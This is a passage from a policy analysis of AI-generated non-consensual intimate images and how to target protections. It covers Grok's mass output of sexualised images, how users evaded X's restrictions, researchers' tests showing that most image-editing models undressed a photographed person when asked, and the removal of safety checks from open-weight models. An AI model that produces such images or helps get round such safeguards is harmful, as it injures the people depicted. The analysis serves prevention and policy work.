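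The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced the most quoted figure. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up to the full set, that gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also included 101 images that appeared to show children, which scaled up to 23,338.

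With a sample of 20,000, chance has little effect on the total, which would fall between about 2.97 and 3.03 million. The figure for children is based on only 101 pictures, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Much of the gap between the CCDH's estimate and The New York Times's exists because the CCDH included men and children. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, which nearly matches the Times's estimate for women.

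The CCDH's method does not support Shultz's description of its total as three million non-consensual deepfakes. "Sexualised" covers far more than nudity, and many requests were for bikinis. A finished picture also cannot establish that the person in it is real or did not consent. The number of people undressed against their will was still plainly enormous, and no helpline or court could have dealt with them one at a time.

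X's first remedy, on 9 January, was to limit image requests to the chatbot on X to paying subscribers, but subscribers could still use it to undress people in images. Ding and colleagues point out that free users could also reach the same model elsewhere, including through the Grok website and app. On 14 January, 16 days after launching the feature, X added technical limits on editing pictures of real people. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing people afterwards. Refusals have to apply everywhere the company offers the model, or users will move to a version without them.

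Governments moved faster than usual against Grok. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported on their first responses on 6 January. France, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were soon investigating, according to TechSpot, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Apple also had leverage through its App Store, and Ding and colleagues cite an April NBC News report that it had threatened to remove Grok.

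X blamed users, and a spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI has since sued some users for allegedly evading its controls. Victims have also sued xAI, and a brief from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office lists cases in California and Arkansas and one brought by a British MP.

The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou still found synthetic NCII in about 3% of the image-producing Grok conversations they sampled in February and March. That figure is not directly comparable with the CCDH's 65%, because the CCDH counted every sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only those they confirmed as NCII. They also had no sample of their own from before the restrictions. Output probably fell a lot, but the size of the fall is unknown.

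### App stores, adverts and payments

A nudifier depends on other companies to host it, help customers find it and process payments. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology behind synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and sort them by role.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites that give access to them |
| Distribution | Social media, messaging services and dedicated sites |
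| Discovery | Forums for makers, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
| Infrastructure | Sites for sharing models and code, hosting and log-in services |
| Monetisation | Payment processors |

A few large companies provide many of these functions. An Indicator audit of 85 nudifier websites, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that Google's log-in service worked on 53. Indicator estimated the trade's income at about $36 million a year, which is trivial for companies of that size. They could drop all of these customers with little loss, and the clerk would not have to do anything.

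App stores can keep out apps that make these images because they approve each app. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women or show them in minimal clothing. Users had downloaded them 705 million times. Both companies removed dozens after journalists asked about them. Both stores' rules already banned such apps, but when the project searched again in April, it found nudifying apps with a combined 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, Harlan and colleagues report.

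The fall from 705 million to 483 million downloads does not measure progress, because the two totals cover different lists of apps. Each download also does not necessarily represent a victim, since many of these apps also do ordinary photo editing and some customers will have used them only for that.

Advertising and search engines bring customers to "nudify" tools. Researchers found that searches for "nudify" and similar terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to at least one such tool within the first 20 results. Journalists have documented thousands of advertisements for these tools on Instagram. In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general asked search engines to steer users away from the tools and asked payment companies to stop serving the sellers.

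Pressure from payment processors led Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, to ban models of real people in 2025. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to another site, Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The pressure worked on Civitai, which had to take payments, but had much less effect on the supply of models, because the files are free to copy.

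### Models that anyone can download

Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. It also hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that run a model in a web browser. Using a Space takes no technical skill, so a colleague with a photograph and a little free time could use one.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined these Spaces for the European research group AI Forensics. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or photograph. Reading the code could miss a safeguard inside the model, so they also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave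 each model the same AI-made photograph and one plain instruction to make the person topless, and seven of the nine did so.

Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A model classified 73% of them, about 790, as sexual. Of these, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7%, around 53, targeted a child. They think these shares understate the problem, because their Spaces did not advertise sexual content.

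The shares could also be too high. A user who got an error message may have tried again in different words, and each attempt would count as a new request. The researchers deliberately kept no account details, so they cannot tell 800 people from 80 who kept retrying. They also do not know how many of the pictures showed real people.

Recognisable people appeared in only about 39 of the 1,081 requests (3.6%). Even a perfect list of famous people to block would have missed the other 96%, while a refusal to undress anyone would have stopped most of the sexual requests.

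Hugging Face can act because it controls the servers that run Spaces. Its rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent. In a letter of 30 July, published on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a senator asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it. A year earlier, when Transformer asked about models of real people for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company invited people to report offending content. This is again notice and takedown, applied to tools, and the clerk will not know which tool somebody used.

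Hugging Face could check what it hosts instead of waiting for reports. In August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. The group ran it on Hugging Face's own collection. Researchers are also working on ways to inspect models retrained on illegal images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) sets out two difficulties. The inspector must avoid generating the illegal images while looking for them, and whoever retrained the model may have hidden the words that trigger it.

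Developers of open-weight image models can include a check on explicit output, as Stable Diffusion's did, but a user who runs the model at home can delete the line of code that applies it. Harlan and colleagues cite a count of nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake variants of such models, 96% of them aimed at women. Hosts can't control a file after someone has downloaded it, so removing a variant from Hugging Face stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies.

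These limits are a reason to build protections into a model before release, while its developer can still choose the training data. They are less of a reason to give up on hosts, because running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience, and the people who submitted requests to free Spaces had chosen the easier route. Removing that route would probably protect the clerk from an impulsive colleague, though not from a determined one.

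### Laws against nudifiers

Of the 63 American state laws on sexual deepfakes that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly dealt with technology companies, and some of those covered only the platforms that host the images. Tennessee and Arkansas targeted the tools used to make the images. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make the prohibited material, while Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue a developer if someone used its tool for that purpose and the tool lacked reasonable safeguards. A purpose-built nudifier that nobody has used yet could therefore break only Tennessee's law, while a general image editor without safeguards could break only Arkansas's, once someone has used it to make such material.

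Minnesota went further in May 2026 by forbidding anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service to let users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, or to do it for them. A picture counts as nudified if it realistically shows an intimate body part that the original did not. Companies face a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use (MPR News, 2026), and the people depicted can also sue. The law exempts work that requires technical or artistic skill, which presumably protects someone who paints a nude by hand. Ding and colleagues read the law as covering apps and websites but not the underlying models.

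The legislature passed the law by 197 votes to one. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Fortune (2026) called the suit a potential test of how far states can go in regulating AI. xAI argued that the law would abridge the free-speech rights of Grok's users, and said that the company already prohibited nude deepfakes made without consent.

A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 31 July and again on 4 September. In the second ruling, the judge found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge also thought that a company facing real and irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while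 the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Neither court has made a final ruling on free speech.

American courts treat pictures as speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must normally show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn to do so. xAI did not dispute that Minnesota has an interest in curbing these images, so the argument will probably be about whether the law is narrow enough. xAI can argue that the law penalises a toolmaker for its users' choices, applies even if nobody else sees the picture, and may push companies to block lawful images to avoid a $500,000 penalty. It could add that the state would restrict less speech by punishing people who publish such pictures instead.

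Minnesota can fairly reply to that last point that punishing publication helps only victims who find out, and many private individuals never do. The law also covers only realistic pictures that add nudity to identifiable people, so it leaves almost all political satire alone. The state seems to have the better argument on the merits, but the appeals court has reason to worry about a penalty of that size for each use.

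The law had some effect before the court suspended it. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reported that Grok had begun to work differently for users in the state, and warned that one product might end up with different safeguards in different places. That would protect the clerk poorly, since a colleague across the state line could still use a version without those safeguards.

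The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the main AI law in the Union's 27 countries, to prohibit systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Some accounts confuse the start date because the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and later.

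A company breaks the rule if it supplies a system intended for such images, or a general system that lacks adequate safeguards and produces them as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The regulation suggests measures such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering output and acting on reports. A company must match current good practice and fix reported weaknesses, but it does not have to make misuse impossible. Fines for prohibited practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

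Seven of the nine models behind the Hugging Face Spaces undressed the person in a photograph at the first plain request, which looks like a clear case of a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. It is less clear which of the model's developer, the volunteer who built the Space, and Hugging Face, which runs it, would be responsible. The regulation makes allowance for open-source releases, whose developers cannot correct copies already in circulation, but it does not exempt them.

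The European text addresses the free-speech objection by exempting cartoons, images of unidentifiable people, medical images and pictures made with consent. It also exempts realistic pictures in which no intimate part is visible, so much of what Grok produced in January, including ordinary bikini pictures, would probably be lawful under this rule.

Bouchaud and Semenzin say that the ban also targets users who create such images, which is true of businesses, but the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a colleague who nudifies the clerk's photograph at home, and only national criminal law can apply. Neither the European ban nor Minnesota's covers the bribery video, because it shows the clerk clothed.

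## Deciding where to aim protection

Comparing protections as different as an image generator's filter, a removal deadline and a helpline takes a common measure. A rough one needs five quantities:

- *N*, the number of people the protection reaches
- *S*, how badly a fabrication would hurt each of them if nobody intervened
- *D*, the share of that harm that happens before the protection takes effect
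- *R*, the share that a denial could repair
- *C*, the cost to lawful use

value = N × S × (1 − D) × (1 − R) − C

The formula multiplies by 1 − D because a protection can prevent only harm that has not yet happened, and by 1 − R because a protection adds little where a denial would have repaired the harm anyway. It assumes that a denial repairs early and late harm equally well. S and C have to be in the same unit, so somebody must make a value judgment about how many wrongly blocked birthday cards are as bad as one fake nude.

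### How each factor affects private individuals

Private individuals probably make up most of the people depicted in synthetic NCII, so aiming protection at them would reach more people, but only if it covers them automatically. If people have to join one at a time, as with a monitoring service, giving a thousand places to famous women will reach more victims, because each famous woman is at greater risk.

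It isn't clear which group suffers the more severe harm. A famous woman may face hundreds of fakes and a payroll clerk only one, but the manager who decides whether the clerk keeps the job may see it.

Private individuals usually learn of a fake later than public figures do, so more of the harm happens before it is removed. This makes a removal deadline less valuable to them, but it doesn't make prevention less valuable. A denial also repairs less of the harm for someone without an audience, such as a clerk, which raises the clerk's priority in the case of a fake confession, though a denial repairs little of the harm from a fake nude for anyone.

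Restricting synthetic media usually interferes less with lawful use when the person depicted is not well known. Voters benefit from satire about ministers, but strangers rarely have a good reason to make a realistic picture of a payroll clerk. However, Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, warns that notice and takedown attracts abusive requests, which can lead platforms to censor lawful and consensual sexual images.

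An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose 700 private individuals and 300 public figures each appear in one equally harmful fake nude, and a denial repairs a tenth of the harm. With a 48-hour removal duty, 80% of the harm to private individuals happens before removal, because they find out late, compared with 50% for public figures. The table shows the harm prevented, counting the full harm of one fake as 1 and ignoring the burden on lawful use.

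| Protection | Private individuals (700) | Public figures (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal within 48 hours of a report | 126 | 135 |
| An image generator that refuses every such request | 630 | 270 |

The deadline is the same for everyone, but public figures get 52% of the benefit while making up 30% of the victims. If a search tool helped private individuals find fakes of themselves as quickly as public figures do, the deadline would prevent 315 units of harm to them instead of 126.

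Giving priority to private individuals therefore mainly means choosing protections that work for them, not moving their reports to the front of a queue. Ordering reports by the number of views a removal would still prevent would often put the actor first, since the actor reports sooner and draws a larger audience. Views are also a poor measure of harm to the clerk. Handling reports in the order they arrive is safer.

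### A celebrity list against a general refusal

Celebrities made up 23.9% of the targets that Fontana and colleagues counted in the Grok data, so a perfect filter against sexualising celebrities would have missed the other 76%. Adding politicians would have reduced the share missed to about 71%. Even a complete list of celebrities, politicians, content creators and adult performers, which would be impossible to compile, would have missed 39%. A rule against sexualising any real person would in principle cover every target.

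The study's labels for public role were right only about half the time, but most of the errors confused private individuals, content creators and "other", so the split between celebrities and everyone else is probably more reliable than the split within the rest. The sample also contains only requests that Grok fulfilled, which may bias the results more. If Grok had already refused half of all requests about celebrities and none of the others, the true celebrity share would be about 39%, and a list would miss the other 61% of requests.

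A general rule also has to cover the right acts. A ban on nudity alone would have missed more than half of the confirmed cases, including requests to put a woman in a bunny suit or make her dress transparent.

No filter works perfectly, and people who are refused can try again or go elsewhere. The shares in the first row of the next table come from the Grok data. The 80%, the five attempts and the 40% are invented.

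| Assumption | Targets protected by a celebrity list | Targets protected by a general rule |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops every request it covers | 24% | 100% |
| It stops 80% of them | 19% | 80% |
| It stops 80% of attempts, and every user tries five times | 8% | 33% |
| It stops 80%, and 40% of refused users succeed with another tool | 11% | 48% |

Both filters get weaker, but the general rule stays about four times better if the same assumptions apply to both. The general rule would do worse than a perfect list only if it stopped fewer than 24% of requests.

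Persistence does the most damage in the table, and a company can act on it. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56.2% of the cases. If X had suspended each user after the first case, and none had returned under a new name, 687 of the cases (45%) would not have happened. The real proportion could well be higher, since the sample included only some of each user's requests. Suspending these users does not require knowing who the victim is.

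It is unknown how many users would move to open-weight models or other tools, and the evidence comes mostly from committed hobbyists. Ding and colleagues report that Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, and that many members then moved to MrDeepFakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* found that activity on the three sites it studied did not fall when MrDeepFakes closed. Someone who types a request under a colleague's post is probably less determined than these hobbyists.

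Moving to another tool also takes more work. Fontana and colleagues point out that making and spreading such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture and posting it. Grok combined them in a single public reply. Users who have to go back to the four steps may still make the picture, but some will give up, and the victim's followers are less likely to see it. Displacement probably weakens a celebrity list more than a general rule, because hobbyists already share ready-made models of famous women.

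False refusals are the main drawback of a general rule, and the Grok study allows a rough estimate of how common they would be. The researchers' detector flagged 2,643 conversations, and 1,117 of those were false alarms. Roughly 48,500 conversations in the study were not confirmed as NCII, so a company that used this detector as its filter would wrongly refuse about 2.3% of harmless image requests, or about seven for every ten it refused correctly. A well-resourced developer should do better, but the rule looks worthwhile even at that error rate, because someone who wanted a holiday picture can reword the request, while the woman in a fake nude has no similar remedy.

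The choice is harder for non-sexual fabrications. Refusing to make any realistic depiction of a real person would stop the bribery video, but also a great deal of harmless editing and political satire.

### How AI developers rank this harm

AI developers publish two kinds of rules about misuse. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A frontier safety framework describes the dangerous abilities the company tests new models for and the safeguards it must have in place when it finds them.

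Sexual fakes are prominent in usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid non-consensual intimate content in the same unranked list as weapons development, harassment and real-money gambling. They also forbid impersonation, scams, election interference and the use of someone's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This last rule covers a fake bribery video as well as a fake nude. The rules on likeness and intimate content do not distinguish between famous and unknown people.

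The safety frameworks rank harms by scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company closely tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, the outcome was not achievable with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three abilities that qualified were helping to make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

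Fake nudes fit the requirement about remedies well, but they fail on severity, and they aren't new, since apps that undressed women already existed in 2019. Whether they fail on severity depends partly on how one adds up harm. UNICEF's estimate of 1.1 million children in nine countries, multiplied by the $150,000 in fixed damages that American law allows for a genuine intimate image, gives $165 billion, not far below OpenAI's bar for severity. The comparison is loose because fixed damages are meant to deter as well as compensate, and no single model was responsible for all those images. It does show that harm spread thinly over many people can reach a catastrophic total without being recognized as one.

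OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But the losses must come from a single incident, so the harms from a million separate fake nudes would not be added together. The document lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a systemic risk. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand, and has set no test levels for it. The company had already removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

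Anthropic makes a similar division. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats, and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and research on social effects. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that it also studies child safety and election integrity.

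The misuse that triggers formal testing at these companies is therefore mainly weapons and hacking. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company judged that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, so it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that image abuse will be given higher priority.

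Companies still take some precautions before release against harms they rank low. OpenAI says it builds in protections against child sexual abuse material before deployment. Its video model Sora 2 checks both requests and finished clips for sexual material, under stricter rules than its image tools, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. But the frameworks set no standard for fabricated images that a model must meet before the company can release it.

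Ranking a pandemic above a fake nude is reasonable, and OpenAI explains that it sets the bar high so that attention matches the size of the risk. But the ranking only justifies putting less effort into the smaller harm, not ignoring it, and testing whether a model will make fake nudes takes little effort. AI Forensics tested nine image-editing models with one picture of an invented person and one plain instruction. A developer could repeat that test with a few hundred pictures and publish the failure rate without taking anybody off biosecurity. Since 2 December, the European ban has also given companies that offer image tools there a legal reason to run the test.

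### The case for putting public figures first

Some of the best arguments for protecting public figures first are about the harm that fakes of them do to other people. A fake video of a finance minister recommending an investment can cheat thousands of savers, and a fake of a candidate on the eve of an election can mislead voters. A fake of the clerk would do neither. If, to use invented figures, 100,000 people see the fake minister and one in a thousand loses €5,000, the total loss is €500,000, more than losing a job would cost most clerks. A denial only partly solves the problem, because in the experiments on fake confessions even a specific warning removed only about half to two thirds of the effect.

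This is a good reason to protect voters and savers, but it calls for different tools, such as checks on financial advertisements and prominent labels. A list of famous names is also more useful here than against fake nudes, because a fake endorsement needs a face people recognise. The 76% figure does not apply here. A funder trying to protect elections should start with candidates, while one trying to protect the people depicted should not use the number of people deceived as a guide.

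Prominence also attracts abuse. Shultz and colleagues report that exposure among European politicians grows with visibility and power, and the 4chan figures for celebrities fit this pattern. When a protection has a cost per person, there is a strong case for giving it to the people at higher risk. If monitoring cost €100 per person (an invented price), finding one victim among women in the European Parliament, where about one in 35 had manipulated sexual images online, would cost about €3,500. In a group where one person in 85 was a victim, roughly the rate in the 2023 survey of adults, it would cost €8,500, and more in practice because the service would miss some fakes of private individuals. A parliament should therefore pay to monitor its members. The same reasoning does not apply to a refusal built into a generator, which costs about as much whether it protects a thousand people or everybody.

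The argument that sexual fakes can drive women out of politics is harder to answer. Shultz and colleagues cite research by the German organisation HateAid, which found that 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work completely. A woman with a press office can deny a fake within the hour and still decide that the job is not worth it, and her constituents then lose a representative. The figure covers women who considered leaving, whether or not they left, and digital violence includes much more than deepfakes. Even so, capacity to rebut is a poor guide to how badly a sexual fake hurts someone.

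This argument does not show that public figures should come first, because private women withdraw too. Riya, the Bangladeshi student, came under pressure to resign from every organisation she belonged to, and nobody counts the women who leave a student society or close an account. The argument is strongest against schemes that exclude public figures on the grounds that they can look after themselves. A general refusal to sexualise real people covers everyone, and it protects politicians from both the image and having to deny it.

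### Visible people with no staff

A town councillor, a streamer with 8,000 followers and a reporter who broadcasts in a minority language are all easy to find and photograph, but none has a press office. There may be many people like them. Content creators were the largest category in the Grok sample, although that label was among the less reliable ones.

Protection schemes designed for celebrities and private individuals can miss people who fall between the two groups. A celebrity list will not include a councillor, and a charity for private individuals may turn the same councillor away. Under American libel law, an elected councillor will usually have to prove actual malice, as a senator would, but without a senator's lawyers. A streamer may be too small to join a creator programme that offers likeness detection. A reporter can respond to a fake in front of their own audience, but a foreign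 moderator may not understand the clip, and a platform that relies on press reports to decide which fakes to block, as Meta did, may miss coverage in the reporter's language.

Eligibility for help should therefore depend on resources, not fame. Services would settle most cases by asking whether the person has paid help with media or legal problems and whether they have a named contact at the platform. Someone with neither needs the same service as the clerk, however many followers they have. Services that can afford to admit everybody could skip the questions.

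This group also has an advantage over the clerk because councils and newsrooms publish their members' names. Researchers could therefore search for local politicians and reporters as Agora searched for members of parliament. A national association of councils could commission a single search for all its members, at very little cost to each councillor.

### Data that would check the choice

Shultz and colleagues argue that regulators should measure success by prevention rather than takedowns, because a rising number of takedowns may mean either better enforcement or more abuse. The most useful records are those that could show that a decision-maker was wrong.

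| Who collects it | What to record | Result that should change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Share of sexualising requests refused, by language and by whether the person is well known, with repeat attempts counted | The general filter stops fewer than about a quarter of requests, so a good celebrity list would do as well |
| Developer | Lawful requests wrongly refused, from a random sample | Wrong refusals greatly outnumber correct ones, so the filter needs narrowing |
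| Regulator | Dates of upload, first report and removal, and whether the report came from an agent, a lawyer or the public form | Removal is equally fast for everyone, so money should go to helping people find fakes |
| Helpline or its funder | How callers discovered the fake, how many days it took, and whether they had paid help | Private individuals find fakes as soon as public figures do, so deadlines deserve more money |
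| Funder of surveys | Whether each victim has a public role | Most people depicted are public figures, so the case for starting with private individuals weakens |

Victims should describe their own status, because software cannot reliably guess it from pictures and profiles. Asking whether they have paid help or contacts at the platform would be enough, and it is less intrusive than asking them to prove they are not well known. Regulators should publish median response times together with those for the slowest tenth of cases, since a platform could handle most reports within a day and still leave a minority, perhaps those in languages its moderators do not read, waiting for weeks.

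Companies are unlikely to supply all this voluntarily. Branum urges them to be more open about how they handle complaints, but X declined when Fontana and colleagues asked for data about Grok in late 2025 under the European provision that gives researchers access to public platform data. The researchers then collected their sample without permission. The dates of reports and removals are in the platforms' own records, so a regulator would have to require the platforms to release them.
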